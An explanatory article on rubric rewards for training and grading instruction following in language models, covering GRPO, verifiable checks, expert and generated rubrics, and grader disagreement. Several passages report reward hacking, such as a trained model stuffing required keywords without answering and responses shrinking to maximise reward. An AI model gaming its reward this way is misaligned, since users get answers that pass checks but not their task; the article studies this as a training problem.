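# Rubric-based rewards for training and evaluating complex instruction following in language models

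## What a rubric reward is and why instruction following needs one

A rubric reward is a score that developers use to train language models on requests with many parts. A person or another model first splits the request into separate requirements, called criteria, which together make up its rubric. A response either meets or fails each criterion. During training, a verifier, which may be a language model or an ordinary program, checks the response against each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a score. Training then adjusts the model so that its later responses score higher. Developers can also use the same kind of rubric to grade finished models, as many benchmarks for complex instruction following do.

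*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,645 prompts from Meta, with rubrics that human experts wrote. In one prompt, a user asks for song recommendations and adds conditions over three turns. The last response must meet four criteria. It must suggest only family-friendly songs and list 10 to 15 of them, as the user asked in the first turn. It must also leave out songs by the Beatles, a condition from the second turn, and repeat none of the earlier suggestions, a condition from the third. The benchmark counts the response as a success only if it meets all four criteria.

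A short program can count the songs if the response puts them in a list, and it can compare the titles with those in earlier turns. Checking for Beatles songs is harder, because a response may give titles without artists, and the program then needs a catalogue to look them up. The program can't judge whether songs are family-friendly, because many songs with innocent titles have lyrics that a parent would object to, and parents disagree about what is suitable.

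### How a reward changes a model

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue the text it is given, which is a poor substitute for answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with no training beyond pretraining. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

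Developers usually correct this in stages. They first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned more. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and training shifts those probabilities. In the simplest version, each trial consists of one prompt and one response, and the reward applies to the whole response.

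A policy that only chases reward can drift into strange text, so developers usually charge it for moving away from where it started. He and colleagues write the objective for rubric training in this form:

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(q, o, r)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here q is the prompt, o the response, r the rubric and R the reward, averaged over many prompts and responses. The second term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy before this stage of training. β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The rubric is the new part of the formula, since older methods compute the reward from the prompt and response alone.

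Many of the experiments with rubrics use an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Earlier algorithms trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and each response receives an advantage, which is its own reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

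$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy answers the song request four times, and one answer meets all four criteria and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the good answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others have about −0.58 each. If all four answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

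GRPO is indifferent to where R comes from. For instruction following there are three main candidates.

### Preference models, programs and rubrics

The oldest of the three is a model of human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe behind the first ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

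Such a model can learn anything that influenced the annotators, including tone and tact, and it might well give a lower score to a list with an obscene song in it. But it returns a single number, which doesn't show whether the list lost points for the obscene song or for repeating an earlier suggestion. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, adds that a reward model can learn to rely on incidental features such as length and formatting, and that one preference label combines every aspect of quality into one judgement. This loss of detail is serious for a request with ten conditions, because a fluent answer that breaks one of them may still look like the better answer.

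*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct response and nothing otherwise. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the correct one. For instruction following, the standard source of checks is IFEval, a benchmark released a year before RLVR.

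Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from instructions that a simple program can verify. They listed 25 types, including word counts, forbidden keywords, JSON output and a ban on commas. They made the 541 prompts by attaching one to three such instructions to a base request, using a language model to help remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then editing the results by hand. GPT-4's score depends on what is counted, since it followed 83.6% of the individual instructions (the criterion pass rate) but followed every instruction on only 76.9% of the prompts (the task pass rate).

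Even these checks can give the wrong result. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, an exact text match fails because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score alongside the strict one. A response passes the loose check if any of eight versions of it passes, including the original and versions with the bold marks, the first line or the last line removed. But this can pass a response that breaks the instruction, such as an overlong answer that meets the length limit only once its first line is removed.

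The larger limitation is that the program checks only part of what a prompt asks for. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requires the name, location and year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The program only counts the words, so an answer within the limit passes even if it gives the wrong builder and the wrong century. Zhou and colleagues deliberately restricted the checks this way because they saw no clear standard for judging instructions such as writing in a funny tone. The gap is tolerable in a benchmark as long as people remember it.

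The gap does more damage in a reward, because training can push the policy to exploit it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on checks of this kind. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The paper also shows a model that had over-optimized the reward. Given a word problem about a flower shop's profits and some required keywords, the model repeated the keywords and never addressed the problem. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) ran similar training on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum and the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. On AdvancedIF, where the rubrics also cover the task, the model's score fell slightly, from 39.2% to 37.4%.

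An obvious fix is to combine both kinds of reward. Pyatkin and colleagues kept the programmatic checks and added a preference model. If a response earned a positive reward from the checks, it gained another 1 when the preference model scored it above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the chat quality, with AlpacaEval at 31.6, but IFEval slipped to 86.1. On IFBench, their own test with 58 unfamiliar constraints, the score was 30, compared with 44.6 for the checks alone. Goldstein and colleagues object to the design itself, arguing that a general quality score does not separate doing the task from obeying the constraints. That seems right, and the objection is stronger for longer requests, because the preference model still produces only one score.

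A rubric instead includes the task itself among its criteria. In the song conversation, the verifier reads the whole exchange and the response, then answers four questions, and the one about families is treated the same as the one about the count. A program can still check the criteria that suit it. RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks.

The experiment by Goldstein and colleagues is good direct evidence that content criteria help, though it is not a clean test. They trained the same small model on document-writing tasks whose reward included requirements about content, and its responses did not collapse into bare keywords. Those tasks also differed from the earlier ones in format and subject, so the team ran another version with plain prompts and IFEval-style constraints. The responses again did not collapse, but the subjects still differed from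 those of the earlier tasks.

For criteria such as family-friendliness, the verifier has to be a language model. Rubric rewards inherit this practice from researchers who began using language models as judges soon after GPT-4 appeared, to score responses or pick the better of two. Wolfe notes that these judges tend to favour longer answers, their own answers and answers in a particular position in the prompt, and that they struggle to grade problems they cannot solve. Narrow questions leave less room for these biases than a general request for a score out of ten. MultiChallenge, a benchmark of difficult conversations, found that judges agreed more closely with human experts when they used prompt-specific rubrics.

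A rubric also doesn't measure anything its author left out. A response to the song request could credit half its songs to the wrong artists and still meet all four criteria. He and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts that overlap with factual accuracy, so this omission is a choice of scope in their benchmark. But when such a rubric is used in training, it gives the policy no incentive to get the artists right.

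### What a person can read in a rubric reward

Advocates of rubrics rely heavily on the claim that they are interpretable. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list this first among their reasons for the approach, since a lone reward number is opaque and people can inspect criteria written in plain language. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asked for hikes in the Ozarks, and the response met six of the seven criteria. It failed the one requiring each trail name to be bold, italicized and underlined, because it used only bold. If only perfect responses are rewarded, this one receives zero, and anyone can see which criterion was responsible. A person can also read the rubric before training starts and remove a criterion that misstates the request. With a preference model, people can neither trace a low score to a specific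 criterion nor correct the criteria before training.

RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), the training pipeline that He and colleagues published with their benchmark, uses a verifier that answers yes or no on each criterion and justifies its answer. A developer can see which criteria earned reward, but can treat the justifications only as hints about why. The verifier was first trained to imitate justifications by human annotators, then trained with reinforcement learning to match the experts' yes or no on each criterion. The second stage did not reward the text of the justification, so the verifier would have lost no reward by giving a plausible reason that played no part in its verdict.

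Some rubric rewards don't give a separate verdict for each criterion. In what Wolfe describes as implicit aggregation, a language model receives all the criteria at once and returns one overall score. A criterion can also be easy to read but vague. Lambert reprints a rubric for a museum curator's request in which one criterion requires exactly five distinct artifacts and another "engaging language that stimulates curiosity". Two careful readers will agree on the number of artifacts but may disagree about whether the language is engaging.

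### From fixed principles to a rubric for every prompt

Written criteria entered this kind of training through work on safety. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model first criticised and revised its own answers using a fixed list of principles, then trained on the revised versions. For the reinforcement learning that followed, a language model received a prompt, two candidate answers and a few principles from the list, and picked the answer that fitted those principles better. The list was the same for every prompt. As Lambert explains, the picks became preference data of the kind that human annotators had previously supplied, so in this stage the principles reached the policy only through preferences. In 2024 Mu and colleagues took a more direct route with Rule Based Rewards, in which plain-language rules themselves served as rewards, according to Shan and Shao.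 Safety was a natural place to begin because safety policies change often, and a developer can edit a list of rules far more cheaply than it can collect new human comparisons.

The practice of breaking a request into yes-or-no questions developed in evaluation. InFoBench, a 2024 benchmark by Qin and colleagues, split 500 instructions into 2,250 such questions, about four and a half each. According to Goldstein and colleagues, these covered both content and form. The benchmark had no training set. In 2025, developers who had seen RLVR work in mathematics wanted something similar for prompts with no checkable answer, and they brought this approach into training. In Rubrics as Rewards, a project from that year that Wolfe describes, language models used reference answers to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each of roughly 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. A 7-billion-parameter model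 then trained on the resulting scores with GRPO.

Rubrics are in one respect easier to write for instruction following than for medicine. A medical rubric needs facts that the question does not contain, whereas a user who asks for 10 to 15 family-friendly songs has already stated the criteria. The rubric writer mostly has to separate them cleanly and leave none out.

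## Writing the criteria by hand

Detailed requests are hard to turn into questions that a verifier can answer. They contain vague phrases such as "around 50 words" and requirements that only make sense together, and they leave out some of what the user wants. Some developers therefore pay experts to write the rubrics.

Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe how experts do this at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. The work on one prompt goes roughly as follows:

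1. The expert reads the prompt and several models' responses to it, then restates in their own words what the user wants and why.
2. The expert prepares a reference response, to have something concrete to grade while drafting.
3. The expert splits the user's intent into criteria.
4. For each criterion, the expert grades the reference response by hand and runs a verifier on it. If the two verdicts differ, the expert works out why and rewords the criterion.
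5. The expert edits the reference response so that the correct verdict reverses, and checks that the verifier's verdict reverses too.
6. A second expert reviews the result independently, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement.

Not everyone reads responses before writing criteria. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write criteria from the instruction alone, so that seeing the responses could not bias them. Their benchmark tests whether a judge picks the better of two given responses, and an annotator who had seen both could easily write criteria that describe the winner. A training rubric, however, has to grade thousands of responses that don't exist yet, and reading a few real ones shows its author which mistakes to expect. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) gives some indirect support for reading first. Experts in that study compared rubrics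 for long research reports and preferred those that pooled material from several reports over those that people had written, though an automated process did the pooling.

### Two collections of expert rubrics

Human experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics in AdvancedIF. Of the prompts, 402 are single requests with six or more instructions each, and their rubrics average 7.4 criteria. Another 736 are conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and their rubrics average 6.1 criteria. The remaining 507 test whether a model follows a system prompt, and their rubrics average 9.8. No rubric has more than 20 criteria.

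He et al. had the same annotator write both the prompt and its rubric, to keep the criteria close to what the prompt's author meant. For a conversation, the annotator chatted with a model and then wrote the final turn. The criteria apply only to the response to that turn. Other people then reviewed the rubric over several rounds. The review is important because an author who knows what a prompt means may not notice that its wording allows another reading.

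The team kept a prompt only if the model's final response failed to follow the instructions. This makes the benchmark hard, but as He and colleagues acknowledge, the prompts are not a fair sample of what users ask. The filter probably also kept some prompts where the model made no mistake and the response appeared to fail only because the annotator's criterion was wrong or too strict. The later reviews presumably caught some of these bad criteria.

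ComplexConstraints has a public benchmark of 75 prompts and a separate training set of 1,000. Each prompt is a single request with 10 to 40 criteria. The benchmark averages about 21 criteria per prompt (1,559 in total), and the training set has a median of 19. The prompts imitate office work, and business writing and scheduling make up 61% of the training set. In one prompt that Surge AI describes, four members of a film crew have caught COVID, and the user needs a memo to the crew, a contact-tracing list, a revised shooting schedule and a letter to the bond company. The memo must not name the sick crew members, and the schedule must respect union rules on rest between shifts. The rubric for this prompt has 33 criteria.

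Surge tested prompts on a leading model and adjusted their difficulty so that some responses would score higher than others. The annotation guidelines in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) include a rule of thumb for difficulty, that the model should fail about half of the criteria.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics are worth their price. According to *Human Rubrics Boost RL 13%*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, customers give Surge a task, and its experts write a rubric that defines success for both evaluation and training. Surge also worked on both collections. Mehta and colleagues call AdvancedIF "independently developed", but according to Surge AI (2025), Meta partnered with the company to build it, and Surge's experts supplied the annotations that Meta used to train its verifier. A gain on AdvancedIF is therefore weaker outside evidence for Surge's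 methods than Mehta and colleagues' description implies.

### How finely to split a request

The usual advice is to put one requirement in each criterion. For example, contributors to *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of reasoning, write two criteria if a response should identify the god of war as Ares and add that Ares is the son of Zeus and Hera. They also put the expected answer in the criterion, so the verifier can check, for instance, whether a response gives a side as 12 metres without working out the length itself.

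Mehta and colleagues argue that splitting criteria can go too far. Suppose a user asks for the notes of a C7 chord, which are C, E, G and B flat. With one criterion per note, a response that lists C, E, G and B gets three out of four, even though those notes form a different chord, C major seventh. Mehta and colleagues therefore stop at the smallest unit that means something to the user, which here is the whole chord, and call this "Maximum Viable Atomicity".

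How much this matters depends on the reward. With an all-or-nothing reward and an accurate verifier, one criterion for the chord gives the same result as four for its notes, since a single wrong note brings the reward to zero either way. With a fractional reward, four criteria give the policy partial credit for a chord with some wrong notes. They also give the chord four times the weight of a requirement left as a single criterion, which the author may not have intended. Mehta and colleagues trained with a fractional reward, so the choice could affect their training.

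### Intent and literal wording

A criterion can match the words of a prompt exactly and still reward a useless answer. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for classes to improve their Spanish and mentions that they already read economics articles in the language. A criteria writer who looks only at "improve my Spanish" might reward vocabulary lists and introductory grammar courses. The user is past that stage, so better criteria would reward advanced courses, economics reading or discussion classes held in Spanish.

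In a clearer example from Surge AI, a user asks how to get the last three characters of each filename in order to extract the file extensions. This works for some files, but not for those with longer or shorter extensions, such as .jpeg and .c. A criterion that requires the last three characters would reward the wrong method and penalise a response that splits each name at its final dot.

The risk with this rule is that people writing criteria will substitute their own guesses for the user's request. The filename example is safe because the user stated the purpose. The Spanish example takes more inference, and someone who reads economics comfortably might still want help with basic conversation. AdvancedIF largely avoids the problem because it excludes prompts with ambiguous intentions and has the people who wrote the prompts write the criteria too. ComplexConstraints deliberately includes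 unstated requirements. In its restaurant prompt, for example, a schedule should not assign pork preparation to staff whose religion forbids pork, even if the manager never says so.

Mehta and colleagues also sort criteria by their effect on the score. Most criteria describe what the user would expect. "Extra Credit" criteria add reward for something helpful that the user did not request, such as inflation-adjusted figures beside historical prices, with no penalty for leaving it out. "Dodged Bullet" criteria subtract reward if a response repeats a likely misconception but add nothing if it doesn't. In their instruction-following run, however, they treated every criterion as required, so the run did not test these two categories. They also do not determine which of their design rules contribute to the results.

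### The flip test

The person who writes a criterion knows what it means, but the verifier has only the text. In one case from Mehta and colleagues, a criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration". A verifier could object to the phrase "his heart" because both words begin with h, though few readers of poetry would call that alliteration. The revised criterion specifies poetic alliteration, defined as "repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds". The phrase no longer counts because "his" is normally unstressed.

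Agreement on one response isn't enough. A good reference response meets most of its criteria, so a verifier that passed everything would agree with the author most of the time. The author therefore edits the response to reverse the correct verdict and runs the verifier again. For the poem, this means adding a line with obvious alliteration. If the verifier still passes the poem, it is not applying the criterion as the author intended.

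The test takes little effort and catches a real problem, but it covers only a few responses per criterion, and the author chooses all of them. During training, the policy generates thousands of responses, which can include phrasings that no author would think to try. A developer who later switches to a different verifier would also need to repeat the test.

### A worked example

In one prompt that He and colleagues print, the user asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed fourth birthday party, written in the voice of a friendly dragon. The first paragraph should have around 50 words, say whose party it is and give two reasons why the child loves dragons. A bulleted list of the date, time and location comes next, followed by the word DRAGON with one letter per line and an adjective after each. Another paragraph must require dragon costumes for parents and children, rule out green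 ones, and say that all presents must match the theme. The invitation should end with a dragon riddle whose answer is how to RSVP. The user also wants only five exclamation points, and the word DRAGON in capitals everywhere except the first paragraph.

An author in a hurry might write six criteria:

- Is the invitation friendly and suitable for a child's party?
- Does it give the date, time and location?
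- Does it spell out DRAGON with an adjective for each letter?
- Does it explain the rules for costumes and presents?
- Does it put the word DRAGON in capitals?
- Does it include a riddle?

He and colleagues also print a response from a Llama 4 Maverick model after RIFL training, and it meets all six criteria. It is a cheerful invitation to Timmy's party, with the details in a list, six suitable adjectives, and a riddle whose answer is email. The same response does much worse on the 14 criteria below, which a more careful author might write.

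| Criterion | Verdict on the response |
|---|---|
| Does the speaker sound like a friendly dragon? | Yes, barely: green is "my favorite color", but dragons are "they" |
| Does the first paragraph have 40 to 60 words? | No, it has 34 |
| Does the first paragraph say whose party it is? | Yes, Timmy's |
| Does the first paragraph give two reasons why the child loves dragons? | Yes, they fly and breathe fire |
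| Does a bulleted list after the first paragraph give the date, time and location? | Yes |
| Does the invitation then spell DRAGON, one letter per line, with an adjective that describes dragons after each? | Yes |
| Does it require dragon costumes for both parents and children? | Yes |
| Does it rule out green costumes? | Yes |
| Does it say that all presents must match the theme? | Yes |
| Does it finish with a riddle about dragons? | No, the riddle has nothing to do with dragons |
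| Is the answer to the riddle the way to RSVP? | Yes, by email |
| Does it use no more than five exclamation points? | No, it has ten |
| After the first paragraph, is "dragon" always in capitals, except in email addresses? | Yes |
| Is "dragon" in lower case in the first paragraph? | No, it has "DRAGONS" |

The hasty rubric gives a perfect score and the careful one gives 10 out of 14. With an all-or-nothing reward, the first becomes 1 and the second becomes 0. A policy trained on the hasty rubric would earn no extra reward for using the right number of exclamation points or writing a longer opening.

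Several criteria in the table depend on the author's judgment. The date, time and location share a criterion because a guest needs all three to turn up. The costume rule and the ban on green have separate criteria because a response can easily include one and omit the other. "Around 50 words" needs a range, and another author might allow 45 to 55, but 34 would fail under any sensible range. The last criterion is the most debatable, because the user may have meant only that capitals were optional in the first paragraph. A rubric author who didn't write the prompt would have to guess or drop the criterion.

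The criterion exempts email addresses because the response gives an address at dragonparty.com, and a verifier that applies the rule literally might fail the response for the lower-case letters. To run the flip test on the exclamation points, the author deletes the last five, which come in two clusters, one after the email address and one at the very end. This leaves exactly five, so the verdict should change from no to yes. If it doesn't, the verifier probably isn't counting, and a short program would do the job better.

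### How far experts agree

Whether the speaker sounds like a dragon is a matter of judgement, and there is good evidence from medicine on how often experts disagree on questions like this. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI, includes physicians' verdicts on whether responses meet particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where each case is one criterion applied to one response. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

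That is worse than it may sound, because most cases had only two graders and about 77% of all verdicts were "met". Two people answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians did better, but by less than one would hope.

Most of the variation in verdicts came from the particular case, and physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad responses and split on borderline ones. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation, so strict and lenient graders were not the main cause of disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, and criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement. These results suggest that clearer prompts and criteria should help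 but would leave most disagreements in place.

Experts probably agree more often about instruction following than about medical answers. About 70% of the HealthBench criteria called for a value judgement, whereas much of the dragon rubric concerns counts, order and capitals. But the vaguer instruction-following criteria may be no easier to agree on than the medical ones. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), people applied the same written criteria to images, discussed where they had differed, and traced many of the disagreements to unclear wording.

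Sometimes neither "met" nor "not met" is the right verdict. In *RAR^2* (2026), experts labelling pairs of criteria and responses had a third option for criteria that should not count towards that response's reward, and they chose it for roughly 13 to 15% of the pairs. Graders with only two options have to pick one even in these cases, and they may disagree. An author can reduce the problem by stating in the criterion when it applies and what the verdict should be when it doesn't.

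There is much less evidence on whether two experts would write the same rubric. For RubricBench, two annotators wrote criteria independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only consensus criteria. This removes idiosyncratic criteria, but it can also remove a real requirement that only one annotator noticed.

Differences between rubrics can greatly affect scores. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three model-written rubrics for each coding task. Scores for the same code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric. If experts' rubrics differ even half as much, a response's score depends more on who wrote the criteria than on chance variation in the grading.

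## Generating rubrics with a model

Experts can't write enough rubrics for large training runs. Surge AI's hand-written training set covers 1,000 prompts, while some generated collections cover more than 100,000. At an hour per rubric, one expert would need about 65 years of full-time work to write 130,000, not counting review. A language model can write a rubric in seconds, but the rubric's quality depends a good deal on the material the model is given.

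### What the generator reads

The simplest method is to give the model only the prompt. This is probably enough for the song request, but it works less well when the user leaves requirements unstated. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *RubricHub* that criteria written from the prompt alone can become generic or fail to match what responses contain, a problem they call "rubric drift".

Developers can also give the generator a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. This helps most with medical questions, whose criteria depend on facts outside the prompt. For open requests, however, the generator may turn features of one good answer into requirements. For example, a rubric might require a particular song because it appears in a sample playlist.

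A rubric generator can contrast good and bad responses. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generated rubrics from pairs in which one response was already marked as preferred, and kept only rubrics that agreed with the preference. This requires preference data. The generator can instead use the policy's current responses, which exposes new mistakes as they appear, but then it has to run throughout training. It can also use material retrieved from other prompts that already have expert rubrics, as *RubricRAG* (2026) describes.

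### How RIFL's generator learned from experts

He et al. trained a generator to write rubrics from the prompt alone. They collected between 20,000 and 30,000 expert rubrics for a separate set of user prompts. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, also their policy and verifier model, for one pass over this data to produce the expert's rubric when given the prompt. The generator wrote rubrics for about 10,000 prompts, and those rubrics supplied the reward in RIFL.

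So the experts wrote at least twice as many rubrics as the generator contributed to this training run. That effort is worthwhile only if the team reuses the generator on many more prompts. With that many expert rubrics, the team could also have trained the policy on them directly. None of their experiments does this, though the comparison would have been informative.

The team tested the generator by comparing its rubrics with expert rubrics held out from training. A language model matched criteria that meant the same thing. The team then computed precision, the share of generated criteria that match an expert criterion, and recall, the share of expert criteria that match a generated one.

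Suppose a generator writes five criteria for the song request. Three match the expert's, on family-friendly songs, the length of the list and the Beatles. The other two require an artist's name beside each title and a cheerful introduction, which the user never asked for. The generator has also missed the ban on repeating earlier suggestions. Its precision is 3/5, or 0.6, and its recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them:

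$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

Because the rubric misses a criterion, the model gets no reward for avoiding repeated songs. Training may even favour repeats, since they make a list of ten songs easier to fill. The unrequested criteria can lower the reward for a response that does everything the user asked. If such a response leaves out the artists, it gets zero under an all-or-nothing reward and 0.8 under a fractional one.

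Fine-tuning raised the generator's F1 from 0.639 to 0.790. He et al. don't report precision and recall separately, so the balance between them is unknown. An F1 of 0.79 could mean 0.79 on both, or a precision of 0.9 and a recall of about 0.7, in which case the generator would rarely invent a requirement but would miss about three in ten of the expert's. The score also treats the expert's rubric as correct and complete. Two experts would not write identical rubrics, so 1.0 is not a realistic target. Without a score for one expert's rubric against another's, it is hard to tell how close 0.79 is to a realistic target.

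### Learning from responses that fail

A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone tends to repeat the prompt. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tried to avoid this by also showing the model examples of failure. They defined a requirement as anything whose absence would make a response fail. For each instruction, they collected responses from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the responses varied in quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then used these responses to list all the ways a response could fail, as yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.

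The team used this method to produce rubrics, which it calls checklists, for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It also gave every checklist one fixed criterion, requiring a direct answer in a suitable tone with nothing off-topic, because some policies in early experiments had learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

When the team compared checklists for 50 instructions by hand, it preferred the failure-based version 56% of the time and the prompt-only version 38% of the time. GPT-4o, rating checklists for 500 instructions, also rated the failure-based version better more often (51.2% against 40.6%). The ratings don't settle which version is more comprehensive, which is the question of most interest here. The failure-based checklists scored higher for comprehensiveness when rated by hand (82.0 against 74.0) but lower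 when rated by GPT-4o (64.8 against 69.2).

In the second part, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of checklist. On IFEval, the model's strict task pass rate was 72.5% before training, 69.5% after training with prompt-only checklists and 72.6% with failure-based ones. On FollowBench, which adds constraints to a request one at a time, the share of responses meeting every constraint rose from 71.4% to 72.8% with prompt-only checklists and to 75.3% with failure-based ones. There was no real difference on InFoBench. The team notes that IFEval results varied somewhat between models, but overall the evidence favours including failures in the generator's input.

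### Reference answers and harder criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write rubrics from reference answers for medical questions, and o3-mini to do the same for science questions. The models wrote about 7.5 criteria per question and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

The reference answers sometimes gave the generator little guidance. One question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence that names ethanol, but the rubric has seven criteria, so most of them must have come from the question or the generator's knowledge. One criterion requires the response to explain the effect of "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

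To compare generated rubrics with human ones, the team used HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians. It trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of the benchmark's prompts, changing only the source of the rubrics, and tested each version on 1,000 others. The policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. The policy trained on generated rubrics scored 35.9% when the generator had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it had not. The test used physicians' rubrics, which ought to favour a policy trained on the same kind, so the near tie is a good result for the rubrics generated with reference answers, although someone still had to supply those answers.

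A better generator can partly compensate for a missing reference. In a related test on slightly more training prompts, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The score was 37.2% with or without pitfall criteria. The team suspects that models are poor at predicting a policy's mistakes, which would help explain why showing the generator real failures is useful.

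RubricHub, a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, combines several of these ideas. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, separately draft criteria from the prompt, a reference response and a list of rules for good rubrics. Another step merges the drafts and resolves conflicts. A model then uses two of the highest-scoring responses to add criteria that separate exceptional responses from excellent ones. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about edge cases and running time.

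Li and colleagues replaced the original *Rubrics as Rewards* rubrics with their own, kept the questions, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each set. The HealthBench score was 47.7 with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. In another experiment, on RubricHub's own medical prompts, rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in one go led to a score of 60.9. Adding the reference responses and rules raised this to 63.8, merging raised it to 65.0, and the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. Much of the improvement over the older rubrics may therefore come from using a newer model to write them rather than from the elaborate procedure, although the two experiments used different prompts.

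The harder criteria are a doubtful fit for instruction following. They keep the reward informative when a strong policy meets all the basic criteria, but they add requirements the user may not have wanted. If someone asks for a short working script, a policy can earn a higher rubric score by learning to optimize the script's running time, which the person didn't ask for.

### Writing criteria during training

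All of these rubrics stay fixed once training starts. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds criteria as the policy changes. At each step, the current policy and a control model each answer a prompt eight times. The control is the policy from either before training or the previous step. For each pair of answers, o3-mini lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. It then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria that count towards the reward alongside the old ones.

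In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric only requires the response to mention that limewater turns milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, but comparing them can produce a criterion that favours the first.

The team supports the method with a bound on the harm that missing criteria can do:

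$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) \rVert^2\big]} \; \lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here g_U is the average training update under a reward that includes every true criterion, and g_R is the update under the rubric as written. The square root measures how sensitive the probabilities of responses are to changes in the policy's parameters. The last term is the total weight of the missing criteria, so the worst-case error grows with that weight. If every response meets a missing criterion, leaving it out changes every reward by the same amount and has no effect on the average update. The harmful omissions are criteria that some responses meet and others don't, and comparing two responses is a sensible way to find them.

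Rezaei and colleagues compared training a 7-billion-parameter model on human-written rubrics, on rubrics that o3-mini wrote in advance, and on human-written rubrics with criteria added during training. The human rubrics beat the o3-mini rubrics on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the trained model's answers with another model's, the win rate was 39.5% with o3-mini rubrics, 46.4% with human rubrics and 55.0% with the added criteria. When the added criteria were drawn from single responses instead of pairs, the win rate was 48.1%.

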